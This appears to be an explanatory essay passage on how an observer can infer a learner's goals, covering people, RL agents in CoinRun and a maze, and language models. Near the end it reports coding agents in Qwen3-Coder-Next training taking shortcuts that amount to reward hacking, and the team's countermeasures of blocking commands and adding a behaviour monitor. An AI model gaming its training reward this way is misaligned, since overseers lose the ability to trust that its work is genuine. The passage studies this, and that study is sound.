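Being watched can also make the record clearer. A learner who wants the observer to understand may slow down at the important moment, or repeat a move she has just corrected. The observer can use these hints if it recognizes them. Otherwise it may infer that moving slowly was the goal.

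### New skills, new beliefs and new tastes

Human goals can also differ from what the process that produced them favoured. Langosco and colleagues point out that evolution favoured people who left more descendants, but people tend to care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. For an observer, it matters more that a person's goal can change while she is learning, and that her choices may not show it.

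Suppose a cook decides each evening between pasta, which always works and is worth 1 to her, and a soufflé, which is worth nothing if it collapses. She multiplies the value of a good soufflé by her believed chance of making one, and chooses by the softmax rule with β = 2. In January she makes a soufflé on 27% of evenings, and in June on 73%. At least three histories fit these figures exactly:

- Her skill improved. Her chance of success rose from 25% to 75%, and she knew it. A good soufflé was worth 2 to her throughout.
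- Her beliefs changed. Her chance of success was 75% all along, but in January she thought it was 25%. A good soufflé was again worth 2.
- Her tastes changed. Her chance of success was 25% throughout, and she knew it, but the value of a good soufflé rose from 2 to 6.

The observer can tell them apart by counting how many soufflés succeed and by asking her to choose between a ready-made soufflé and a steak that is worth 4 to her. Because the soufflé is already made, her choice doesn't depend on her skill or her beliefs about that skill.

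| What changed | Successful soufflés, January and June | Choice of soufflé over steak, January and June |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 25%, 75% | 2%, 2% |
| Beliefs | 75%, 75% | 2%, 2% |
| Tastes | 25%, 25% | 2%, 98% |

In practice, these changes are hard to separate. A cook who develops a taste for soufflés makes more of them and, within a few months, gets better at making them as a result. An observer also can't easily tell whether she came to like soufflés or discovered that she had liked them all along, since she makes the same choices afterwards either way. How much she enjoyed her first soufflé might settle the question, but an observer can't learn that from her choices.

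Højmark and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with language models. In early experiments, they told a model only one party's preference and watched whether the model followed it. But a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership would adopt a style after reading that European law required it, because the model inferred that the leadership must approve of the law. Its changed belief about the leadership looked like a preference for obeying the law, so the later experiments gave the two parties opposite preferences.

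A learner may also get better at something that began as a means to an end. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests in a maze. Each chest used up a key, and there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. They then gave it a maze with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the attempt trying to pick up the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

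A guitarist who practises scales every morning might be preparing to play songs, or might have come to enjoy the scales themselves. Her progress at scales looks the same either way. An observer would learn more by seeing whether she keeps practising scales once doing so no longer improves her songs.

When there is a teacher, the order of improvement may reflect the teacher's plan. A learner driver may spend a month getting better at reversing in an empty car park because her instructor starts every pupil there. The plan can also hide her progress. If the routes get harder as fast as she improves, she'll make as many mistakes in her tenth lesson as in her first. Repeating an early route would reveal the improvement, and letting her choose the next one would give some evidence of why she wants to drive.

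### Correction under changed conditions

Improvement can still be evidence of a goal. If a learner keeps correcting one kind of error even when the payment, the setting and the audience all change, most other explanations for the improvement fail.

Suppose the girl at the piano keeps fixing her rhythm. If she cares about rhythm, she fixes 90% of her mistakes in any circumstances. If she cares only about the money, she fixes 90% in paid pieces and 30% in unpaid ones. Even a hundred corrections in paid pieces don't help the observer choose between these explanations, because both predict corrections there equally often. But if she fixes five mistakes in a row in unpaid pieces, that favours the first explanation by 3⁵, or 243 to 1. Corrections made when she thinks she is alone would also be evidence that she isn't performing for someone.

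Training levels have to vary in whatever distinguishes the rival goals. The levels in CoinRun varied widely in obstacles and enemies, which taught the agents to cope with new levels, but the coin stayed at the right-hand end. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the misgeneralisation. The similarly titled *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins placed anywhere.

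A small amount of variation won't always be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that when the situations that separate two goals are rare in training, an agent with the wrong goal still does almost as well as possible on average. In CoinRun, if a right-running agent finishes every level and happens to hit 55% of the displaced coins, it loses only 0.9% of the total reward when 2% of the coins are displaced. The paper's remedy is to train on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the reward it could have got. This reduced misgeneralisation but did not always prevent it.

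An observer, too, would learn little from the average score about whether the agent wanted the coin, but might learn more from a few levels with the coin in an unusual place. The observer should look especially at what the agent does after running past the coin. If the agent turns back, it is correcting something that is a mistake only if the coin matters to it.

Even conclusive evidence of a learner's goal doesn't establish what its designer intended. An observer can look for evidence of that intention in how the designer responds when the score rises. The Qwen team, which trained Qwen3-Coder-Next, responded to its agents' shortcuts by blocking commands that combined a repository link with network access, and reported that manual checks confirmed the hacking had effectively stopped. Later in 2026, the team wrote in *The Verification Horizon* that securing the environment in advance is not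 enough, because improving agents may find shortcuts that are hard to predict, and it added a monitor that watches the agents' behaviour during training. Both changes made a successful shortcut worth less. They show that the designers wanted the agents to work out the answer, though an observer who saw only the agents might have thought the point was to find it.
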